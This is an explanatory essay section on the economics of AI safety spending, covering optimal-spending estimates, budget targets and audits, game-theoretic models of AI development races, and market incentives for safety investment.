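The best share falls if spending reduces risk much less effectively than in the main case, because safety spending is then a poor use of money. It also falls if spending is much more effective, because a smaller sum then removes most of the risk that can be removed. These figures ignore people not yet born. If society also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share rises to 29.5 percent.

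Society should spend nothing if the risk is below about 0.24 percent. In the main case, the first dollar buys about $4.20 worth of safety, but this falls in proportion to the risk, and below that level the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth. Someone who puts the risk at 0.2 percent would therefore spend nothing, while someone who puts it at 0.5 percent would spend more than $2 trillion a year in the United States alone.

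To account for this uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. These risks are low by the standards of the field. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

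The weakest part of the model is its assumption about how much spending reduces risk. Economists have studied the value of a life for decades, but nobody has data on how much extinction risk would fall if a year's GDP were spent on reducing it, so Jones tries a wide range of values. The model also sets no limit on how fast a society can spend money well. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026), about nine times everything OpenAI spent in 2025. There are not enough trained safety researchers to use that much money next year.

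Spending on AI safety could include more than research. Jones compares his results with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mostly in lost output, to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3 percent. Slower growth from introducing AI more cautiously could likewise count as safety spending. Jones told Gilson that he could not give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". His model supports this if the risk from AI is near 1 percent and spending can reduce it.

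The same arithmetic shows why a developer that counts only a tenth of the harm as its own loss might spend nothing on safety. In Jones's main case, the first dollar it spent would bring it a benefit worth only 42 cents.

### A third of the research budget

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed a more modest target for companies, calling for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan reports. For OpenAI, which spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, a third would have been about $6.3 billion. For Anthropic, a third of research computing in the first half of 2026 would have been about $3.2 billion, compared with the roughly $580 million implied by its own estimate. The comparison is imperfect because the proposal covers whole budgets, not just computing, and "ethical use" is a broad category, but these differences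 alone are unlikely to account for a fivefold gap.

Unlike Jones's figure, the one-third proposal does not depend on an estimate of the risk. That makes it easier to agree on, but the required share stays the same whether models are harmless or very dangerous. A developer can also reach it without doing more safety work. If 6 of its 100 units of research go to safety, it can meet the requirement either by raising safety research to 50 units and keeping the other 94, or by leaving safety research at 6 and cutting the rest to 12. The cut might still reduce the danger by slowing the arrival of more capable models.

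A target for safety research has to take account of where the extra computing power comes from. Gan models a developer that initially gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research leaves the pace of development unchanged. Moving it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free once development is finished. Which option leaves customers worse off depends mainly on how much of that freed computing power they could use. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of one frontier developer's computing spending in 2026 went to something other than paying customers. With a split like that, taking the extra from capability research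 is the better option in the model.

The timing of safety work also matters. Gan considers a scenario in which full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, then shifts computing power from customers to safety research, so that customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period. If safety research gets most of the extra computing power early on, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Early work helps more because what researchers learn reduces the danger at every later stage. These percentages follow from assumptions about the risk and are not forecasts, but the advantage of early work is a good reason to doubt that a fixed yearly share is the best target.

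### Can a spending target be enforced?

The main objection to any spending target is that companies can meet it by relabelling existing work. A developer that reports spending 6 percent on safety could start counting its work on reward hacking, factual accuracy and reliability as safety research, and might reach a third without changing any of its experiments. Nobody would have to lie, because managers who need a higher number will tend to count doubtful cases as safety research, and researchers will learn to title their projects accordingly.

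Dean and Larsen propose to address this problem through records and audits. Each company would log every computing job, with its owner, its code and data, and the hours of chip time it used. It would classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects that it had not counted as capability research. These projects would be a random sample weighted toward larger ones. An outside auditor would check the results, and false reports would carry legal penalties. Dean and Larsen expect executives facing such penalties to check their own figures more carefully.

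With additional safeguards, they argue, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their main purpose, verifying a large cut in capability research, which in their illustration falls from 66 to 20 percent of all computing power. It would be much less helpful for checking a safety budget. If the error is 6 percent of all computing power, it could be as large as everything Anthropic reported spending on safety research in July.

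An audit also cannot show whether the money was well spent. A company could run thousands of costly tests that reveal nothing new, or put weak researchers on the safety team and keep the best ones for its next product. Defenders of targets can answer that waste is a reason to supervise spending, not to spend little. Jones's results give them some support. Even if spending a year of GDP removes only 20 percent of the removable risk instead of 50, the best share is 7.2 percent of GDP. But in his model the best amount is zero when spending reduces risk too little, and a badly run safety programme could be that ineffective.

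An alternative is to set a safety standard for the model and let the company find out what it costs to meet. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar argument about the company's training pause. According to The Next Web, she thought that slowing down should mean giving a developer enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than imposing a fixed delay. A standard would remove most of the reason to relabel research as safety work, because a company would gain nothing by reporting a larger safety budget. But it would depend on tests that can reliably tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and developers do not yet have such tests for the most serious risks. A minimum budget could at least pay for the research needed to create them.

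## Why might competition push safety spending down?

A developer that neglects safety to get ahead of its rivals bears some of the risk itself, so it has to weigh a better chance of winning against the chance of winning with a dangerous product. Researchers study this choice with mathematical models of races and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than an outcome that competitors could reach only by acting together.

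### Teams that choose their precautions once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

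A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, the teams' skills usually differ so much that dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because AI groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If a team reduces its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

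s = µ / (e × n)

or at full precaution if the fraction is above 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions. Five teams each choose s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. An extra rival makes each team less likely to win anyway, so carelessness costs it less, while the gain from overtaking somebody stays the same.

Information about skill makes the race more dangerous still. The table applies the model's formulas to µ = 2.

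| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When all skill levels are public, the leader also cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close. In the two-team rows, good news does not offset this added risk, because teams that know nothing already take full precautions.

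More teams make the race more dangerous, with one exception. If teams know only their own skill, and skill matters a great deal, more teams can make the race safer. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

### Firms that can respond to each other

Real companies watch their competitors and adjust their speed in response. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may occur and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's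 profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by moving along the threshold. Which is stable depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs. Because the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant rate that would be equally harmful to a firm racing from the threshold.

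When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this, both earn more by racing. Joint restraint then can't last, because either firm can secure at least that much by racing alone. If a firm's rival will race whatever happens, the firm gives up a larger amount, (1 − g)α, by slowing down, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. Racing therefore stays stable until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

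With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard | What is stable for firms that start level at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing. The firms cannot sustain pacing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing. Permanent racing is no longer stable |

These results apply to firms whose choices depend only on the current state of the race. If firms can also reward or punish each other for past conduct, racing is still the only outcome when the hazard is low and firms care little enough about distant profits. In the example, caring that little means that the discount rate and the hazard add up to more than 5.

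In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down while its rival races only gives up its lead, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Even when the hazard is high, firms that start far above the threshold keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because a firm gains little by racing when safety is advancing almost as fast as it can. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain pacing.

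Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide new models until they release them. A firm can then break an understanding to pace itself without its rival noticing until the release. With g = 0.5 and a hidden period of six months, it builds a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Between the lower and upper cutoffs, pacing survives only if the hidden period is short enough. Below the lower cutoff, it fails no matter how quickly firms release their models, and above the upper cutoff, it can survive any delay. An outside evaluator who reports on unreleased models would in effect shorten the hidden period.

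This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because teams in their model choose only once. Learning that a rival is close can therefore only change how much risk they take. Firms that compete repeatedly can use information to detect cheating and respond to it. Repeated competition is the more realistic assumption for companies that release several models a year, at least until one of them expects to win outright.

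### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear of disaster can hold firms back. Tan (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players decide when to deploy a very powerful AI, and a disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. As a result, a worse disaster does not delay deployment and only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

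The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens when one side waits. Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating, so waiting doesn't prevent the disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader lowers the danger by stopping, and the follower may stop too once it has caught up.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question for two countries. Pausing is in both countries' interest if they think losing control of AI would be harmful enough. In some cases, though, the leading country pauses while the trailing country races because it sees a chance to overtake. A company deciding whether to hold back a model therefore needs to know how close its rivals are. If the nearest rival is a month behind and will not stop, a longer pause delays the danger by only about a month.

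### How much the contest adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the forces that make companies race. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies each put half of their computing power into capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

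A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan calls the required amount a hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, where 1 percent is roughly one percentage point of risk when risks are small. Under the common rule the hurdle is 0.25 percent. For a racing company it is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), N is the number of companies, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves a company's odds of commercial leadership (0.075 per month), and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner (one half).

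| Part of the hurdle | Why it makes a company go faster | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Later profits are worth less | 0.25% |
| Shared hazard | The company ignores the losses that its speed imposes on its two rivals | 0.50% |
| Contest | Arriving earlier takes the prize from somebody else | 7.5% |
| Total | | about 8.3% |

The contest's large apparent effect comes from an assumption, not a measurement. Gan assumed that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The contest therefore accounts for whatever discounting and the shared hazard could not explain. The 75 percent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Still, the calculation shows that if companies race this fast despite so much danger, discounting and the shared hazard are too weak to fully explain why.

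The contest's share of the total risk also depends on which cause Gan removes first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the companies already count the full hazard of their own research, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead, the average drops to 44 percent, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

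Gan's model also suggests that forcing companies to spend more on safety would help less than it first appears, because safety work makes racing less dangerous and companies respond by racing faster. If every company had to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent of computing power, leaving none for customers. With the same safety budgets and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. Better safety methods have a similar effect. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent at the old speed, but companies would speed up and raise it to 66 percent.

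This differs from Fudenberg and Koh's result that faster safety progress favours restraint. Firms in their model can slow down together because each responds to the other, whereas companies in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it. Real companies can respond to their rivals, but only to actions they can observe.

In Gan's model, one company achieves little by holding back alone. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies.

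### The number of competitors

In Gan's main case, companies also race harder when there are more of them. The hurdle rises from 5.0 percent with two companies to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four, while the share of computing power used for research rises from 11 to 50 to 95 percent. Each added company brings its own computing power, so the industry's total grows along with the number of competitors.

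*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

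There is also a critical number of firms above which they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Below that number, they can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Giving every firm more resources, as in a funding boom, always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe on arrival depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public developer could help in some circumstances.

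### A two-firm game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reduces the AI race to a game that people can play in 20 minutes. In each round, each of two players chooses safe development, which moves them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. Each earns 1 point if both choose safe and 2 points if both choose unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 points and the safe player earns 0.6. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and the player who has moved further by the end wins 100 points. If they tie, each gets 50.

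Unsafe development can also make a player lose everything, but only if that player wins or ties. The probability is p for a player who chose unsafe development in every round and p/2 for one who chose it in half the rounds.

When both players always choose safe, each earns 9 × 1 + 50 = 59 on average. The other totals are calculated the same way.

| Your choice throughout | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
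|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p) × 121.6 | (1 − p) × 68 |

Against a safe rival, safe development is at least as good as unsafe development if 59 ≥ (1 − p) × 121.6, which means p ≥ 1 − 59/121.6 ≈ 0.515. Against an unsafe rival, the condition is 5.4 ≥ (1 − p) × 68, which means p ≥ 1 − 5.4/68 ≈ 0.921.

If p is below 0.515, a player does better with unsafe development whatever the rival does. But when p is above 0.132, two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones, because 59 then exceeds (1 − p) × 68. Between these two values, the players face a collective-action problem. At p = 0.3, for example, two unsafe players earn 47.6 each. Each would earn 59 if both switched to safe development, but a player who switches alone gets 5.4.

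When the risk of ruin (p) is between 0.515 and 0.921, a player does best by matching its rival. At p = 0.6, a player facing a safe rival earns 59 from safe development and 48.6 from unsafe, while a player facing an unsafe rival earns 5.4 from safe development and 27.2 from unsafe. The outcome is therefore stable if both develop safely or both develop unsafely. Above 0.921, safe development is better against either rival, so the risk of ruin has to be very high before a player will stay safe while the other races.

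The thresholds apply to players who choose once and stick to it. If players can react to each other, unconditional safety is not stable in any of the three versions that Fernández Domingos and Han analysed, where p was 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. An opponent can choose unsafe once, then play safe and win by half a step. In a nine-round game with p = 0.9, that single move brings a 10 percent risk of losing 110.4 points but raises the opponent's expected payoff from 59 to 99 points. The only stable strategy at p = 0.9 is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move, so that a rival who plays unsafe faces retaliation.

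### How people played it

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paid them 2 pence for each point they earned. The 340 who finished played in pairs as companies racing for technological supremacy, with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent.

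The experimenters had predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's general taste for risk would matter, but neither prediction held. They later added the 10 percent group, whose higher rate was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not after they adjusted for participants' age, sex, nationality and taste for risk.

People's choices instead depended on how the race was going. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, so players who had fallen behind took more risks. That result was barely significant, and lost significance when the analysis left out players' first moves. It did not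 hold for players who had just chosen unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data afterwards, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

The experiment can't show that competition made people less safe, because every participant had a competitor. The stakes were also a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The best-supported finding is that people tended to match a rival's unsafe choices, which is also what one would expect from the middle range of the game.

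### How language models played it

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) repeated the game with seven language models as players. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average at 54 percent, but its individual games followed different patterns.

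The best predictor of the next move also differed between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the opponent's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. This resembles the human tendency to take risks when behind. But when its instructions described a company executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Without such instructions, GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about 85 percent of the time in every position. Adding players did not consistently make the models more or less safe.

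Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but predicted the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. A model can therefore produce a plausible series of moves without understanding its position. These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for company managers, and they provide little evidence about competition itself.

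### If safety work also improves the product

In most of these models, safety and speed compete for the same resources. A team that takes more precautions has a lower score, and a firm that spends more on safety finishes later. Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't include safety spending. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and firms can only decide whether to wait for it.

In the two-firm game, the conflict between individual and joint interest depends on safe development being slower. Suppose safe development were as fast as unsafe development but still cost 1 point a round. By the game's payoff formulas, a safe player would then earn 59 against any rival, and an unsafe player would earn (1 − p) × 68. Both thresholds would fall to 0.132, the point above which the players are better off if both are safe. The conflict would disappear even though safety still cost money. If safety work also earned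 back its cost, for example by attracting customers, a safe player would earn 68, and any risk would make safety the better choice.

Better reliability can reduce the risk of disaster even if it makes up for only part of the ground a team loses by taking precautions. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, five teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 that know nothing about anyone's skill have a 60 percent chance of disaster. If better reliability made up for half of the lost ground, each team would double its precautions to 0.8, and the chance would fall to 20 percent. In the supply-chain model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, competition can even raise safety.

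Safety research may also slow a company down less than the race models imply. In Gan's model, it uses 5 percent of computing power, close to the 6 percent that Anthropic reported for research and development in July 2026. By Gan's formula for arrival times, a company that moved all of that computing power into capability research would finish the 18-month period only about two weeks sooner, and its odds of winning the prize against either rival would improve by about 4 percent. Holding back a finished model for three months would delay the company far more. Competition is therefore likely to put more pressure on release delays and lengthy tests than on research budgets, although a company short of money may cut its research budget too.

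Work that improves both safety and capability can leave the danger unchanged. For Fudenberg and Koh, the danger depends on the distance between capability and the safety threshold. A training method that raises both by the same amount improves the product without reducing that distance.

The race models are most convincing for safeguards that mainly protect people other than the customer, such as those that stop a stranger from using an AI model to plan an attack, because customers have little reason to pay for these safeguards.

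## When do customers give companies a reason to invest in safety?

Customers give a company a financial reason to make its product safer when failures would cost them money and they can tell a safer product from a riskier one. A bank whose chatbot misquotes its mortgage terms may lose clients, so it should be willing to pay more for a model that makes this mistake less often. In the economic model in Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, competition among the businesses that use an AI model can push their safety spending above the level that would earn the industry the most profit.

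### A provider and its competing customers

One provider rents a model to several downstream firms that sell similar products, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. The model lowers each agency's costs, but sometimes it makes a mistake, such as giving a traveller wrong legal advice about a cancellation. The agency then pays through a damaged reputation or a penalty. The provider bears none of this cost directly. The participants act in four steps, each looking ahead to the later ones:

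1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the access fee, is

c = a + b / N^β

Here a is the cost that remains however well the model is trained, b is the extra accident cost that safety training can reduce, and β is how quickly training reduces it. If β = 1, doubling the safety data N halves the extra accident cost. The amount of data is N = k + n^ρ, where k is the firm's own data, n is the provider's, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The provider's data counts for less because it is less relevant to the firm's task. If ρ = 0.5, 100 data points from the provider are worth 10 of the firm's own.

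### Why firms spend more than suits the industry

A firm's interest in safety depends on A, the profit it gains for each unit by which its cost falls. In Tsoy's model,

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

where m is the number of firms, M is the size of the market and γ is how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Each firm's output is q = (1 − a − w) / (2 + γ(m − 1)), where w is the provider's computing cost per unit. For the industry as a whole, the gain from the same fall in one firm's cost is

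A_ind = 2Mq / (2 + γ(m − 1))

Suppose γ = 0.5, M = 1 and 1 − a − w = 0.6. With two firms, q is 0.6 / 2.5 = 0.24, so A is 0.96 / 3.75 = 0.256 and A_ind is 0.48 / 2.5 = 0.192. The difference of 0.064 is profit that the safer firm takes from its rival, which raises the firm's profit but not the industry's total. With five firms, the safer firm takes 0.025 from each of its four rivals, so the difference grows to 0.1.

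| Number of firms | Gain to the firm (A) | Gain to the industry | Gain to the industry and its consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.256 | 0.192 | 0.336 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 0.114 | 0.028 | 0.107 |

Competition leaves each firm with fewer sales, which lowers the value of preventing accidents, but it also gives each firm more to win from its rivals. In this example the first effect is stronger, so each firm spends less on safety as the number of firms grows, even though its spending rises relative to what would be best for the industry as a whole.

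The last column adds the benefit to consumers from lower prices and higher output. By that measure, firms invest too little when there are two or five of them and slightly too much when there are ten. With γ = 0.5, the switch from too little to too much comes at seven firms. Firms can therefore invest more than is best for the industry but still less than is best for everyone in the market.

A firm adds data until the next point costs as much as it saves, at N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the cost of a data point. With β = 1, b = 0.01 and λ = 0.000001, two firms would each collect about 51 data points, and five firms would each collect about 42. A is 32 percent lower with five firms, but each firm's data is only 17 percent lower because the first points prevent the most accidents.

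### Why the provider may spend too little

Data from the provider helps every firm at once, so it can be the cheapest way to make all the products safer. But the provider pays for the data before negotiating fees, and the firms know it can't get that money back, so it receives only part of what the data is worth to them. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

In the example with five firms, the provider's data costs a quarter as much per point as the firms' own, ρ is 0.5, and bargaining gives the provider half of each firm's gain through a fixed subscription. The provider then chooses 25 data points, though 100 would be best for the provider and the firms combined. If one of a firm's own data points costs one unit, going from 25 to 100 points would cost the provider 18.75 units. The provider's data would then be worth 10 of each firm's own points instead of 5, which would save the five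 firms 25 units in total. Only half of that saving, 12.5 units, would return to the provider as higher fees, so the provider would lose 6.25 units.

The products are equally safe in both cases because the firms want 42 points of data and collect whatever the provider doesn't supply. The provider's low spending therefore makes safety more expensive without reducing it. But if the provider's data is cheap enough, or if it has enough customers, the firms stop collecting their own data, and every point the provider leaves out then makes the products less safe.

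Providers also invest less in safety if they charge by the amount of text processed, because firms then use the model less and the provider captures less of the value of its safety work. In the example, the provider would choose about 18 points instead of 25. Most of Anthropic's business customers pay by use, so usage pricing is closer to the real market.

### Standards, fines and subsidies

A regulator can require each finished product to meet a minimum level of safety. In the five-firm example, a standard below 42 points changes nothing, because the firms already exceed it. A standard of 43 makes the products safer and slightly increases the combined benefit to firms and consumers. A standard of 100 makes them much safer, but costs about 34 units per firm even after the savings from fewer accidents. Each firm shares that loss with the provider, which receives a lower fee. If the standard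 is too strict, firms may stop using the model.

The regulator can instead set a minimum for the provider's model. A minimum of 100 points would force the provider to make the investment it would not make on its own, and the firms would gain more than the provider lost. In Tsoy's model, neither kind of standard lowers total safety investment. An earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that weak safety regulation could backfire, but Tsoy attributes that result to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs.

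Fines work by raising b, the avoidable cost of accidents. Doubling b would raise the amount of data each firm wants from 42 points to 59 but lower profits. A subsidy that halved the cost of the firms' own data would have the same effect on safety and leave profits higher, but someone has to fund it. As long as the firms still collect data themselves, a subsidy to the provider would not change safety and would only reduce the industry's cost of reaching the same level.

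Making the provider liable for accidents doesn't always increase safety investment. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, investment and profits stay the same, because the provider recovers its new costs through higher fees. Adding liability beyond what the firms already bear increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and investment can fall.

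### What the model leaves out

Tsoy models everyday errors whose frequency falls smoothly as developers add training data, not catastrophes. The model also assumes that the firms are identical, that none can use AI to drive the others out of business, and that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. The last assumption matters most for the results on standards. A real regulator would need a test that companies could not pass by training for the test alone.

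The main version of Tsoy's model has only one provider. In an extension with several providers, firms can threaten to switch, so fees fall but safety investment stays the same. This result holds only if switching is difficult, since otherwise price competition would leave providers with no profit from serving customers. Unlike in the race models in the previous section, no provider in Tsoy's model can gain by releasing its product before the others.

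The main calculation counts harm to consumers only if the firm pays for it, through a fine or a lost sale. An appendix adds the harm the firm doesn't pay for. If each accident that training can prevent harms consumers as much as it costs the firm, the right-hand figure in the table rises from 0.188 to 0.338 in the five-firm example, about twice the firm's own incentive of 0.175. But safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, and if most of the harm is a kind that training can't prevent, the extra sales can do more harm than the extra safety avoids.

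### Which harms do buyers feel?

The strength of a customer's interest in safety varies with the type of failure.

| Failure | Who bears most of the harm | Does the buyer have a reason to pay to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the buyer's customers wrong information | The buyer and its customers | Yes, if the customers complain, sue or leave |
| The model leaks the buyer's confidential files | The buyer | Yes |
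| A public chatbot insults people | The buyer, through its reputation | Yes, especially if it is a well-known brand |
| Another customer uses the same model to attack a hospital | Patients and the hospital | Hardly any |
| The model flatters a user into a bad decision | The user and people close to them | Often not, because the user may enjoy it |
| The provider loses control of a very capable model | Everyone | Very little, since one buyer's choice barely changes the risk |

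A company that sells mainly to businesses should therefore invest heavily in accuracy, confidentiality and polite behaviour even without regulation. Some of that work also reduces more serious dangers, but it does little to stop strangers from using the model in attacks.

### How much do buyers pay for safety?

Businesses care about the risks they take on with AI. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe uncertainty about these risks as a major barrier to adoption in large companies. They add that, to keep up sales, AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover losses such as legal claims. A supplier would be unlikely to accept open-ended liability if its customers did not value the protection. However, an indemnity only moves the cost of an accident to the supplier, and it makes the product safer only if the supplier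 then decides that prevention is cheaper than paying claims.

Tomei and colleagues express the value of an AI investment to a cautious buyer as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (aversion to risk × standard deviation of the return)

Suppose buyers value an AI model at its expected return minus its standard deviation times their risk aversion. One model has an expected return of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, and a safer one has an expected return of 95 and a standard deviation of 20. A buyer with a risk aversion of 0.5 values them at 80 and 85, so it would pay up to 5 more for the safer model. A buyer with a risk aversion of 0.1 values them at 96 and 93 and chooses the riskier one. Tomei and colleagues argue that buyers become less averse to risk during waves of enthusiasm for AI. If so, customers will give companies the least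 reason to invest in safety when AI adoption is fastest. The formula also covers only the buyer's own returns, so it leaves out harm to other people unless that harm affects those returns.

Buyers must also be able to recognise a safer model. Suppose a safer model is worth 10 more to a buyer and costs the provider 7 more to make. If the buyer thinks a safety claim is only 50% likely to be true, it will pay at most 5 extra, and the provider will not make the safer model. If a trusted auditor can confirm the claim for 1, the total extra cost is 8, which is still below 10, so the sale becomes worthwhile again. This is why Tomei and colleagues emphasise audits, disclosure and purchasing standards, though they do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public.

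Price is a strong competing concern for customers. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, the head of the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating", and that some open models were just as good. A business that switches to an open-weight model to save money also loses the provider's monitoring, which protected third parties more than it protected the business.

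The same article reported that in April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards. This is equally consistent with businesses valuing Anthropic's reputation as the more cautious of the two and with businesses preferring Claude's programming ability. Customer counts can't separate these explanations, because every buyer gets the model's abilities, price and safety together.

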